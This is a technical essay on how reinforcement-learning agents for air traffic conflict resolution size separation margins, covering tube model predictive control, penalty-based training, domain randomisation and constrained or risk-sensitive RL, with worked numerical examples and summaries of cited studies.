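The target applies to collisions, so an agent can meet it even if its chance of losing separation is higher than one in a billion. *Review of Current State of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Other Advanced Techniques* (Sherry, Shortle and colleagues, 2023) splits the risk into the probability of losing separation and the probability of a collision after separation is lost. The second depends heavily on how the aircraft lost separation. Suppose A and B have wingspans of 120 feet, the errors are normal with σ = 1 NM, and the plan has a margin of 3.1 NM. If B turns as ordered, the chance of a collision is less than one in a trillion. If the pilot ignores the order and nobody intervenes,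 it is about one in 500. If pilots ignore 1% of orders, those cases account for practically all of the collision risk.

Real airspace shows a similar pattern. In *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM*, Moek and Smeltink (2005) studied a plan to reduce the minimum vertical separation from 2,000 to 1,000 feet over Africa and the Indian Ocean. The risk from errors in measuring and holding altitude met its target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, but adding operational errors, such as aircraft flying at the wrong level, pushed the total above the overall target of 5 × 10⁻⁹. ICAO adds up vertical risk over the South Atlantic in the same way. Over the North Atlantic in 2025, the sideways risk was 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, just within the target, but the vertical risk was 22 × 10⁻⁹, with 44% of it due to two long-lasting events.

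Reich's model also assumes that pilots and controllers take no avoiding action, which makes its estimates cautious. That caution does not make up for leaving out gross mistakes, because the sizes of the two effects have little to do with each other.

### Tightening a constraint

Control engineers can size a margin without using probabilities. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Tube model predictive control is a version for systems whose disturbances have a known maximum size. It plans as if there were no disturbances, but tightens the constraints, which means it keeps the plan away from every limit by at least the largest deviation the disturbances could cause. The "tube" is the region around the plan in which the real system must stay.

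Suppose each step adds a disturbance of at most w, and feedback leaves a fraction a of the deviation from the step before. After k steps, the largest possible deviation is

w × (1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹)

If a is less than 1, this never exceeds w / (1 − a). In the earlier example with 36 ten-second steps before the closest approach, the disturbance is at most 0.1 NM per step, and all of it affects the miss distance. Without correction, a is 1 and the deviation can reach 3.6 NM, so the agent has to plan a miss distance of 8.6 NM. If the autopilot removes a tenth of the deviation at every step, the deviation stays below 1 NM, so 6 NM is enough. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies the method to a two-wheeled balancing robot with a = 0.815, so the tube never grows beyond 5.4 times the size it has after the first step.

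The designer can increase the tightening with each step or apply the largest value throughout. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) gives the formulas for both. *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (2019) also allows for errors in the estimated state, which for aircraft would include radar error.

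Tube control guarantees that no disturbance within the bound can break the constraint, whatever the error distribution. The drawback is that the agent must plan for the largest deviation in every encounter. The bound also cannot usefully include the case of an ignored instruction, because that deviation is m + 3 NM, which exceeds the margin m however large m is.

### A designed or a learned margin

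A designer can set the margin directly, for example by making the agent treat 8 NM as the minimum. Or the agent can learn from its rewards and the errors in its simulator how much distance to leave.

Other people, such as regulators, can check a designed margin by asking which flights were used to estimate σ and repeating the calculation. The margin also applies in situations that were rare or missing in training. Its weakness is that one number has to serve very different encounters. The 4.9 NM that suits an order given six minutes ahead is more than twice what is needed at two minutes and too little at ten. Designers can set separate margins for different look-ahead times, but they need many more once they also allow for climbs, aircraft types and weather.

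A learned margin can depend on everything the agent observes. The agent might leave more room around a descending aircraft and less between two aircraft that the wind carries equally. The margin also depends on how the reward weighs delays against losses of separation. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025), for example, penalizes the agent for lost separation at the separation minimum itself, so the agent has to learn any extra distance.

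Researchers cannot determine a learned margin by inspecting the network, so they have to measure it by running many encounters. If errors in the simulator's model have made the margin too small, tests in that simulator will not reveal the problem.

Some methods combine the two. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) learns the bound on the disturbances from data and calculates the tightening from it, so people can still inspect the calculation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a neural network learns to predict whether the system will stay safe over a fixed period, and the safety condition includes a positive margin on top of the prediction. The safety guarantees in *ProSh* (2025) depend on the accuracy of a similar network, and the paper proposes adapting the margin to that accuracy during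 training.

For air traffic, the best choice is probably a minimum margin that the designer sets and the agent can increase. The designer can base the minimum on recorded errors at each look-ahead time, and the agent can leave more room where it has learned that flights vary more. This wastes some fuel in easy encounters, but the aircraft keep a margin even in situations the simulator never produced.

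## Training for average reward under simulated disturbances

The part of the margin that the agent adds for itself comes out of training. In the commonest method, designers add random disturbances to the simulated flights and train the agent for the highest average reward. Each round has five steps:

1. The simulator draws a scenario, such as A and B six minutes away from a 2 NM pass.
2. The agent observes the scenario and chooses an action, such as a ten-degree left turn for B.
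3. The simulator disturbs the outcome. For example, B's pilot turns 12 seconds late, in a wind 8 knots stronger than forecast.
4. The reward function scores the result. It takes off points for the detour and many more for a loss of separation.
5. The training algorithm updates the policy, usually after a large batch of such attempts.

The same turn can earn different scores in different encounters. Suppose the reward function subtracts 1 point for each nautical mile of margin and 100 points for a loss of separation. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 NM, the ten-degree turn, with its margin of 1.9 NM, scores −1.9 in 34 encounters out of 35 and −101.9 in the other. The critic learns by reducing its squared prediction error, which is smallest on average when it predicts the mean, so its prediction settles at about −4.8. The policy then shifts towards the turns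 with the best mean score.

### How the penalty sets the margin

With these prices, the agent has to find the margin m with the lowest average cost:

cost = m + K × P(loss of separation)

K is the penalty for a loss of separation. With K = 100, going from a margin of 2 NM to 3 NM costs 1 point and lowers the chance of a loss from 2.3% to 0.13%, which saves 2.1 points. Going from 3 to 4 NM costs another point and saves only 0.13. The best margin lies in between, where a little more distance saves exactly what it costs. At that point, K times the height of the bell curve equals 1, which gives

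m = √(2 ln(K / √(2π)))

| Penalty K | Best margin | Chance of losing separation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 NM | 1 in 21 |
| 100 | 2.7 NM | 1 in 300 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 NM | 1 in 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 NM | 1 in 43,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 NM | 1 in 5 million |

Each tenfold increase in K makes losses of separation 11 to 14 times rarer. It adds about 1 NM to the margin at the top of the table and about 0.5 NM at the bottom. If K is below 2.5, no turn raises the average reward, so the best policy is to leave B on its course and accept the loss of separation.

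The failure rate depends on errors in the simulator as well as on the designer's choice of K. An agent trained with K = 1,000,000 and a simulated standard deviation of 1 NM leaves a margin of 5.1 NM. If the real standard deviation is 1.6 NM, the earlier figure for an order given six minutes ahead, the agent will lose separation about once in 1,300 encounters instead of once in 5 million. Designers who have a particular failure rate in mind can write it into the training problem as a limit instead of guessing K.

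### Why very large penalties are hard to learn from

An agent can learn from a penalty only if it sometimes incurs it, so setting K very high, as the table seems to suggest, can fail. Suppose the agent already leaves the best margin for K = 1,000,000, and the algorithm updates the policy after every 10,000 encounters. Only about one batch in 500 will contain a loss of separation. In the others, the agent is penalized only for its detours, so each update makes the turns slightly smaller. Losses of separation start to appear in most batches only when the margin has shrunk to about 3.7 NM. By then the true average penalty, including detours, is more than 100 points per encounter, compared with about 5 at the best margin.

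When a loss occurs, it adds 100 points to the average cost per encounter in its batch. The update then pushes the policy hard towards larger detours, or towards anything else that differed in that encounter. The losses stop, and the margin starts shrinking again.

The size of this effect follows from the standard error of the average penalty, which is about K√(p/N) for a failure rate p and N encounters. At the best margin for K = 100, a batch of 10,000 encounters gives a standard error of 0.06 points. At the best margin for K = 1,000,000, the standard error with the same batch size is 4.4 points, and reducing it to 0.06 would take about 58 million encounters.

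If the critic fails to predict a loss of separation, its error is a million points, which adds as much to the squared-error loss as a trillion one-point errors. One such encounter can overwrite much of what the critic had learned about detours. Dividing all the rewards by a million removes the large numbers, but it also makes the penalty for a detour almost negligible.

A graded penalty works better because it also applies to near misses, which are much more common than losses of separation. Carvell et al. and Brittain et al. both use one. Another remedy is to create more conflicts by training in denser traffic. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024) examine this approach in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, noting that the training data is unbalanced because losses of separation are rare.

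With a graded penalty, however, the margin depends on the shape of the penalty as well as on the errors. In one encounter between aircraft on opposite courses, Carvell and colleagues' agent kept them 18 NM apart, a margin of 13 NM. Their safety penalty at a predicted 10 NM is less than 2% of the penalty for a direct hit, so the last 8 NM barely reduced the penalty. The extra distance more likely comes from imperfect training or from the agent turning aircraft in ten-degree steps.

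### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's own parameters between episodes. Let ξ stand for all of these parameters together, such as the wind, the pilot's delay and the bank angle. The designer chooses a probability distribution for ξ, and training looks for the policy that maximises

average over ξ of (expected return in a simulator with parameters ξ)

In one episode, B might have a 15-knot headwind and a pilot who takes five seconds to respond. In the next, the air is still and the pilot takes 25 seconds. The values stay fixed within an episode, so an agent that receives some past positions can learn to recognise them.

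How well the agent can recognise the level of disturbance affects both safety and efficiency. Suppose that K is 1,000 and that the error has a standard deviation of 1 NM in half of the episodes (calm) and 2 NM in the other half (rough). An agent that knows which kind of episode it is in will leave a margin of 3.5 NM in calm episodes and 6.5 NM in rough ones, and it will lose separation about once in 2,400 encounters. An agent that cannot tell them apart will leave 6.1 NM every time and lose separation about once in 1,700 encounters, even though its average margin is about 1 NM larger. Almost all of its losses happen in rough episodes, where the rate is one in 830, and a single average over all episodes hides this.

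If the range of the parameters is too narrow, the agent will meet conditions in real traffic that it never met in training, and if the range is too wide, the agent will take long detours to guard against conditions that do not occur. Recorded flights, such as those used to build Project Bluebird's digital twin, are a better basis for the range than round numbers.

Designers can also randomise events that no margin can absorb. If the simulated pilot ignores one order in a hundred, a batch of 10,000 encounters contains about 100 ignored orders, enough for the agent to learn to check whether B has turned and to repeat the order if it has not. If pilots ignored one order in a million, the agent would hardly ever practise this.

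### Manoeuvres that deviate from the order

In 2019, Duc-Thinh Pham and colleagues published two studies in which aircraft did not exactly follow the manoeuvres that the agent ordered. The agent in the first study resolved about 87% of conflicts between two aircraft at various noise levels, according to *Tactical Conflict Solver Assisting Air Traffic Controllers Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

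The second study, *A Machine Learning Approach for Conflict Resolution in Dense Traffic Scenarios* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2019), added up to 13 other aircraft. A and B would fit well among its scenarios, in which all aircraft fly at 400 knots, the minimum separation is 5 NM, and the two aircraft in conflict are four to eight minutes from their closest approach.

The agent directs one aircraft of the pair, choosing when it leaves its route and where it turns back towards its original exit point. Let a be the planned distance to the first turn, b the length of the diverted leg and ν the noise level, which is 0, 2, 5 or 10%. The simulator moves the first turn along the route by a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance νa. It then shifts the return point in both directions by errors with variance νb. A 20 NM leg at 10% noise gives a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of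 about 1.4 NM.

A manoeuvre earns up to 100 points if it keeps the aircraft at least 5 NM from all others, with fewer points the farther its turning points are from the original conflict. Otherwise, it earns a penalty. The agent searches for a good manoeuvre by moving the return point up to 5 NM per step. It stops after ten steps, or sooner if it finds a manoeuvre worth at least 40 points. The simulator adds the noise only after this search, then calculates the final reward.

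Pham and colleagues based the training on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which one network proposes a single action and a second network, the critic, predicts its score. Training shifts the first network's proposals toward actions with higher predicted scores. To choose the time of the first turn, the program compares times 30 seconds apart and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

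| Noise level | Success with 2 aircraft | Success with 15 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 99% | about 98% |
| 10% | about 91% | about 81% |

Noise and traffic together had a worse effect than expected from their separate effects. In dense traffic, the safe return points form small, scattered patches, and a random shift can easily move the aircraft out of one.

"Success" here means a score above 40, so a manoeuvre that kept all the aircraft apart but took too long a detour counts as a failure. At 10% noise, the share of conflicts that ended in a loss of separation was therefore at most 9% with two aircraft and 19% with 15, and it may have been much lower.

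The agent was also given the noise level, as the first number in its state, which a real agent would not know. In operation, it would have to estimate the noise from the weather or from recent flights. If it could not, it would have to leave more room in calm conditions or accept more failures in rough ones.

The noise model favors early turns. The error in the first turn grows with a, so an aircraft that turns immediately does so exactly on time, whereas a real pilot can be late in following any instruction. The model also leaves out pilots who ignore or mishear instructions.

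The critic usually predicted higher scores than the manoeuvres earned, especially in dense traffic. Pham and colleagues consider this harmless as long as the critic ranks the options correctly. That is true if it overestimates all of them by about the same amount, but if the amounts vary, a program that picks the highest prediction will tend to pick an overrated manoeuvre.

*Tactical Conflict Solver Assisting Air Traffic Controllers Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* represents uncertainty with a buffer instead of random outcomes. The method adds up to 1 NM around each predicted position when checking for conflicts, and the agent receives the buffer size as part of its state. This is a designed margin, and its cap is low compared with the along-track error, which has a standard deviation of 1.5 NM after six minutes at the growth rate given by Paielli and Erzberger.

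The agent resolved 87.1% of 1,000 test conflicts, and 81.2% when the traffic was 1.4 times as dense. These results resemble those of the Pham studies only by coincidence. The test was demanding because a solution had to keep both aircraft clear of all others for 12 minutes, but the program tested each pair twice, giving the first order to a different aircraft each time, and counted the better result. Two of the six combinations of training settings trained worse than the rest, possibly because their rewards were too small to guide the network, which is the opposite of the problem with huge penalties.

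### Late responses, wind and false positions

*Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning* (Badea, Groot and colleagues, 2022) trained one policy to steer ten aircraft at the same altitude to their destinations. Every five seconds, the policy could change each aircraft's heading by up to 22.5 degrees and adjust its speed. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions so that it explores more. All aircraft shared one reward, summed over the group, to discourage helping one aircraft at the expense of another.

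They used three disturbances:

- Another aircraft's reported position could be wrong by up to 500 metres (0.27 NM) in any direction.
- A wind of up to 30 metres per second (58 knots) blew over the whole area, with a new strength and direction in each episode.
- An aircraft could take up to three seconds to carry out an action.

The position offset is observation noise because it changes only the position the agent observes. The wind and the delay are outcome noise because they change where the aircraft goes. The wind is also a simple case of domain randomisation.

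| Disturbances | Losses of separation per episode | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 248 |
| Wind, and position offsets with 50% probability | 0.48 | 249 |
| Wind, and position offsets at every step | 0.79 | 251 |
| Delays with 50% probability | 0.78 | 248 |
| Delays to every action | 0.83 | 244 |

Each figure is an average over 100 episodes. If losses of separation occur independently, chance alone will typically produce differences of about 0.1 between rows. Chance is therefore enough to explain the small improvement in the second row, though Badea and colleagues suggest that false positions may have made the agent act earlier. The increases of about 0.3 are probably real, unless separate training runs vary a great deal by chance.

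Each row describes a different policy, tested under the disturbances it had trained with. The table therefore shows how hard each environment was after training, but not how much training with outcome noise helped, because Badea and colleagues did not test the policy from the first row in the other environments. Pham and colleagues did not make this comparison either.

The wind was a weaker test than its strength suggests, because a uniform wind does not change the distances between aircraft that hold their headings and airspeeds. It mostly makes destinations harder to reach. The three-second delay was also short, and would reduce the miss distance by only 0.04 NM for B's ten-degree turn six minutes ahead. The delay mattered more to this policy, which made its strongest speed changes only when another aircraft was already very close. After the delay, the aircraft changed heading and speed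 instantly, which made them easier to control than real ones.

The reward may account for some of the losses. It subtracts 10 points for a loss of separation and about 0.035 points for each step flown ten degrees off the direct course. For B's six-minute turn, each mile of miss distance would lower the reward by about half a point, so K would be about 20 if each loss were penalized only once. With that K and errors of 1 NM, the best margin is 2.0 NM, and the aircraft would lose separation about once in 47 encounters even after perfect training.

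Traffic density affected losses far more than any of the disturbances did. When Badea and colleagues tested the policy from the first row with 20 aircraft instead of ten, losses rose from 0.52 to 7.22 per episode, a 14-fold increase, although the number of possible pairs only quadruples. Another policy, trained with 20 aircraft and also able to use a second altitude, averaged 1.48. Designers who randomise wind and delays should therefore vary the amount of traffic too.

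### Two recent results on observation noise

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty in observations, actions and the environment. Outcome noise covers the last two. Two recent studies of drones and air taxis mostly concern uncertainty in observations, and their results seem at first to conflict on whether training with noise helps.

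*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compares two agents that control a drone's speed and heading, one trained with normally distributed noise on the observed positions and the other without it. *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations* (Fremond, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several trained versions of a ground-based system with a baseline trained in ideal conditions.

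| | Vlaskin and colleagues | Fremond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances in training | Position noise | Position noise, lost communication, sensor defects |
| Safety measure | Losses of separation | Critical safety violations |
| Effect of training with disturbances | Minor difference | Threefold reduction for the most resilient version |

The difference is most likely due to the kind of disturbance. If the reported position of B is wrong by a random 0.1 NM, the predicted miss distance changes by at most 0.1 NM, and the next report is as likely to be wrong in the opposite direction. A policy trained without such noise will still choose nearly the same turn.

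Lost communication can be much worse. If the agent keeps using B's position from a minute ago, B appears to be 6.7 NM farther from the crossing point than it is. The predicted miss distance rises from 2.0 to 6.7 NM, the conflict seems to disappear, and an agent trained only on fresh data has no basis for giving an order. Training with interrupted data can teach the agent to leave more room when a position is old, if its input includes the position's age.

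Another possibility is that the agent Vlaskin and colleagues trained without noise already kept enough distance. Both this agent and the one trained with noise lost separation less often than Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a fixed rule by which aircraft steer apart as if they repelled each other. Position errors are known to degrade MVP, and Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues (2024) had studied how they affect MVP and related rules in *Autonomous Separation in U-Space*. If ordinary training produces a margin larger than the position errors, adding those errors to the training will change little. This explanation is compatible with the first, because a margin large enough for small random errors would not be large enough when the reported position is a minute old.

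The two groups also measured safety differently, which could explain part of the gap. Training might prevent the most dangerous approaches while leaving the total number of losses of separation almost unchanged. The threefold reduction also comes from the best of several versions, and an effect selected this way tends to be smaller when someone repeats the experiment.

Unequal tuning is another possible cause. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, better training settings alone improved robustness by an average of 66% in methods already designed for it. A comparison between two agents is therefore fair only if the researchers tuned both with equal care.

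Fremond and colleagues also found that their most resilient version coped with a mix of cooperative and non-cooperative aircraft as long as the non-cooperative ones kept to their intentions. It did somewhat worse when none of the other aircraft cooperated and they changed their intentions during the flight. Training with missing data can teach an agent to be careful about where another aircraft is now, but to anticipate sudden turns, the agent also needs to train with aircraft that make them.

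## Limiting the probability and the severity of failure

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on failures, such as one loss of separation in 1,000 encounters, instead of guessing the penalty K. Training then searches for the policy with the highest return among those that meet the limit. If the errors or the return lost to a detour change, the limit stays the same, whereas a designer using K would have to search for a new value.

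The designer gives each unsafe step a cost, separate from the reward. A limit can apply to the average of a flight's total cost, C, to how often a flight fails, or to how bad the worst flights are.

### Three limits

A constrained MDP limits the average, written E[C]:

maximise E[return] subject to E[C] ≤ b

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure:

P(failure at any point in the flight) ≤ p

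A cap on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst flights, where α is the fraction of flights that count as the worst:

CVaR_α(C) = average of C over the worst fraction α of flights ≤ b

Suppose again that the error in the miss distance between A and B is normal with a standard deviation of 1 NM. A chance constraint of one in 1,000 requires a margin of 3.09 NM. If a loss of separation has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, E[C] is the probability of a loss, so a cap of 0.001 on expected cost requires the same margin.

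With that margin, the worst thousandth of encounters all end below 5 NM. A CVaR limit could require those encounters to average at least 5 NM. The average of the worst fraction α of a normal distribution lies φ(z)/α standard deviations from the mean, where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the point that cuts off that fraction. For one in 1,000, this is 0.00337/0.001, or 3.37 standard deviations, so the margin has to be 3.37 NM and B has to turn about half a degree further.

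Expected cost differs from the probability of failure when the cost counts time. If B ignores its order and passes A at 2 NM, the aircraft are within 5 NM of each other for 58 seconds, about ten of the six-second steps used by Carvell and colleagues. If each of those steps costs 1, a cap of 0.001 allows only one such encounter in 10,000. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove that a cap on the expected number of unsafe steps always implies a chance constraint with the same limit, but a chance constraint does not always imply the cap.

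Because the limit applies "at any point in the flight", the margin must also account for repeated encounters. If a flight has 20 independent encounters, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of losing separation, about 2% of flights will lose separation. Keeping the risk for the whole flight to one in 1,000 requires a risk of about one in 20,000 per encounter, which takes a margin of 3.89 NM.

### Slight infringements and rare collisions

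Let the cost be the number of nautical miles by which the miss distance falls short of 5 NM. One policy lets the aircraft pass at 4.95 NM in one encounter out of ten, and another causes a collision in one encounter out of 1,000. Both keep the aircraft well apart in all other encounters.

| Measure | Frequent slight infringements | Rare collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.005 NM | 0.005 NM |
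| Chance of losing separation | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average cost in the worst tenth | 0.05 NM | 0.05 NM |
| Average cost in the worst thousandth | 0.05 NM | 5 NM |

A cap on expected cost cannot distinguish between these policies. A one-in-1,000 chance constraint on losses of separation can, but it accepts the policy that causes collisions and rejects the one that causes slight infringements. A CVaR cap of 0.1 NM correctly does the reverse if it applies to the worst thousandth of encounters. If it applies to the worst tenth, it accepts both policies, because it averages each collision with 99 uneventful encounters.

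A chance constraint also leads to the right choice if "failure" means a collision or a near mid-air collision. CVaR needs a cost that measures severity. If the cost is always 0 or 1 and the failure probability is below α, CVaR equals that probability divided by α, so capping CVaR is just another chance constraint. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses a 0-or-1 cost for robot navigation but a graded cost for speed. For aircraft, miss distance is an obvious graded measure.

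### Lagrangian training

The standard way to train under a cap on expected cost is to let the program adjust the penalty. The penalty per unit of cost becomes a variable λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent flies a batch of encounters with its current policy.
2. The program measures the average return and the average cost.
3. It updates the policy to increase return − λ × cost.
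4. It adds η × (average cost − b) to λ, where η is a step size, and never lets λ fall below zero.

λ rises while the policy's average cost is above the limit, which gives safety more weight, and falls once the average cost drops below it. If each nautical mile of margin lowers the reward by one point and the limit is one loss of separation in 1,000 encounters, λ should settle at about 297, the value of K for which the best margin is 3.09 NM.

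The Lagrange multiplier λ may not settle. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ adds up past violations and so responds late. It keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the policy is already improving quickly. By the time the policy meets the limit, λ is too high and the agent makes needless detours. Then λ drifts down, the margins shrink and the violations return.

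A strict limit makes λ rise much faster than it falls. With a limit of 0.1%, a batch in which 10% of episodes lose separation raises λ by 0.099η, but a batch in which none do lowers it by only 0.001η, so reversing the increase takes 99 batches with no loss of separation.

Stooke's remedy, taken from control engineering, is to make λ depend on the present violation and on how fast the cost is rising, as well as on the running total. In one simulated robot task, this damped the swings and greatly reduced the violations. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same technique to limit how often an inspecting spacecraft enters a keep-out zone, given errors in its navigation and manoeuvres.

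Even a well-damped multiplier does not guarantee safety during training. It responds to violations only after they happen, and the convergence proofs assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so training can pass through many unsafe policies before it converges. In a simulator these violations hurt nobody, but training can stop while the policy is still unsafe. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested finished policies on a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 25. Two Lagrangian methods that performed the task well had average costs of 47 and 48.

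Mestres and colleagues avoid the multiplier's delay by building the limit into each update. Their program chooses the policy change closest to the direction that most increases return, among those that satisfy a condition meant to keep the policy within the limit. They prove that, with high probability, any violation during training stays below a bound that depends on the bias in the program's estimates and the number of flights per update.

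The method was tested on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, which had to reach changing targets among obstacles, some flying towards it. Training included random delays, thrust errors and disturbances to the drone's velocity. In simulation, the policy had a low rate of safety violations throughout training and a return comparable to ordinary PPO with safety penalties. PPO broke the safety limits more often, and larger penalties made its training unstable. The policy then avoided obstacles on the real drone without further training.

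The experiments used fewer flights per update than the proof requires, so the drone's performance is evidence for the method but not for the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues also found that a true chance constraint, which gives one pass or fail per flight, tended to stall learning. They replaced it with a penalty for every unsafe step and a smaller one for coming close to the boundary.

### Showing the agent its remaining allowance

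A policy that sees only positions and speeds will act the same way whether the flight has been uneventful or has already used up most of its permitted cost. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the unspent share of the allowance to the state, a technique known as state augmentation. The share z starts at 1 and falls with each cost c:

z after the step = z before the step − c / b

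Once z drops below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal reward.

Suppose each flight is allowed up to 60 seconds between 5 and 8 NM from other aircraft. B's ten-degree left turn uses 48 seconds, which is acceptable at the start of a flight. If B has already used 45 seconds in an earlier encounter, only 15 remain, so the agent observes z = 0.25 and has to order a turn of a little over 12 degrees. An agent that could not observe z would have to order the larger turn every time or sometimes exceed the allowance.

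The benefit is smaller for losses of separation themselves. Their allowance is zero, so z stays at 1 until the first failure and can't help predict it.

Sootla and colleagues aim for a cost limit that holds in every run. In their double-pendulum test, methods that capped the average cost met the cap but were unsafe from some starting positions, even though the simulator had no randomness. The augmented agent stayed within the limit from every starting position. In a harder navigation task, it exceeded the limit in a few runs.

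In theory, the method needs an infinite penalty and a policy that never breaks the limit. No such policy exists for A and B if the errors are normally distributed, because every margin has some chance of failing. In practice, Sootla and colleagues found that raising the penalty to 100 reduced violations, but some violations returned at 10,000 and 100,000, probably for numerical reasons.

A visible allowance also makes chance constraints easier to calculate. Average costs add up step by step, but failure probabilities do not, because whether the next cost breaks the limit depends on how much the flight has already spent. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, include the remaining allowance x in the state. The probability q of exceeding the limit then follows from the next step:

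q(s, x) = average of q(s′, x − c) over the next states s′

The program estimates the transition probabilities from samples and uses the worst values consistent with those samples. The number of samples needed to certify a policy grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the gap between the policy's failure probability and the limit, so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed.

Lu and Yi compared a chance constraint with a cap on expected cost in a simulated power grid with a battery, where the chance of a serious overload had to stay below 15%. To guarantee this by limiting only the average, they had to set the cap at 15% of the overload limit, which ruled out some policies that met the chance constraint. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the chance-constrained method found the best policy in all 60 trials. The capped-average method produced no policy with 10,000 samples or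 fewer. With a million, its return was only about 0.2% lower, so its main disadvantage was the amount of data it needed. The grid had a small, finite set of states, unlike air traffic.

### Critics that learn the spread

An ordinary critic predicts the average future cost of an action. A distributional critic predicts the distribution of future costs, so the agent can avoid an action whose average cost is tolerable but whose worst outcomes are dangerous. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent takes two steps, each costing 1 with a probability of 0.9, under a total cost limit of 1.95. The average total is 1.8, which is below the limit, but the agent exceeds the limit in 81% of episodes.

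Their algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic, trains one network to predict the mean of the future cost and another to predict its variance. It treats the cost as normally distributed and calculates

CVaR = mean + (φ(z)/α) × standard deviation

It then runs Lagrangian training with this value in place of the average. Despite its name, the algorithm limits the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, not the single worst outcome.

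The normal assumption fails when pilots sometimes ignore orders. In the earlier example where pilots ignore 1% of orders, the formula puts the average miss distance in the worst thousandth of B's ten-degree turns at 5.2 NM, which looks safe. The true average is 2.0 NM, because the pilots ignored the order in all of those encounters.

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) added a version of its critic that learns quantiles, the levels that the cost stays below in given fractions of cases. This version was more cautious and worked better when costs were not normally distributed. The number of quantiles still limits how rare a failure such critics can represent. One of Tetteh and Fleming's critics has 16 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest at about 97%, so a failure that happens in 1% of cases falls above its highest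 quantile.

The critic's errors can also affect the multiplier λ. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that if the critic underestimates tail costs early in training, the penalty stays too low. Updating λ from the costs of recent episodes avoids this, though those episodes may not include a rare failure either.

*Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Communications* (2025) describes a simple simulation in which a drone collected data from ten ground sensors around a risky area. An ordinary agent that learned by flying spent 10% of its time steps in that area, while a distributional agent trained on recorded data spent 1%. An agent trained on recorded data without a distributional critic also entered the area often, which suggests that the critic caused the improvement.

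Tetteh and Fleming compared average cost with the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. Across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, the worst tenth averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. One algorithm had an average cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but its worst tenth averaged 139.

They then tried stricter methods on two of these tasks, including a visible allowance, a multiplier driven by the tail and a quantile critic. In 38 training runs, stronger safety pressure drove the return towards zero without bringing the tail within the limit. On tasks where simulated robots had to run below a speed limit, several methods controlled the tail and kept a high return. Even some ordinary Lagrangian agents did so when trained with a stricter safety limit.

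The task seems to have mattered more than the algorithm. A running robot can slow down slightly and still earn most of its reward, but a robot surrounded by hazards may have few routes that are both safe and useful. In one task, the worst-tenth cost was 41 with one hazard, 82 with four and 177 with eight, while the return hardly changed. With 16 hazards, the cost reached 397 and the return collapsed. These figures come from a single training run at each setting, but they resemble what Badea and colleagues saw when they doubled the number of aircraft. If crowded airspace leaves the agent with no good manoeuvre, changing the constraint will not help.

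### One in a billion

All of these methods estimate the risk of failure from flights that fail or nearly fail. If the failure rate is at a limit of one in a billion encounters, a batch of 10,000 almost never contains a failure. The measured rate is then either zero or at least 100,000 times the limit, which is too coarse for adjusting a multiplier. Running a billion six-minute encounters on one copy of a simulator 50 times faster than real time would take about 228 years and produce one failure on average. Simpler simulators are much faster, but speed does not make the simulated errors match the rarest real ones. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) describes the same problem for distributional critics, which model the tail poorly because they have so little data there.

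One response is to limit an event more common than the failure itself. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) assigns a cost whenever a robot comes within a danger distance, well before it would collide. For A and B, a margin of 6.0 NM gives a one-in-a-billion chance of passing within 5 NM and a chance of about 1 in 740 of passing within 8 NM. A designer could cap the probability of passing within 8 NM, since this would happen 13 or 14 times on average in 10,000 encounters.

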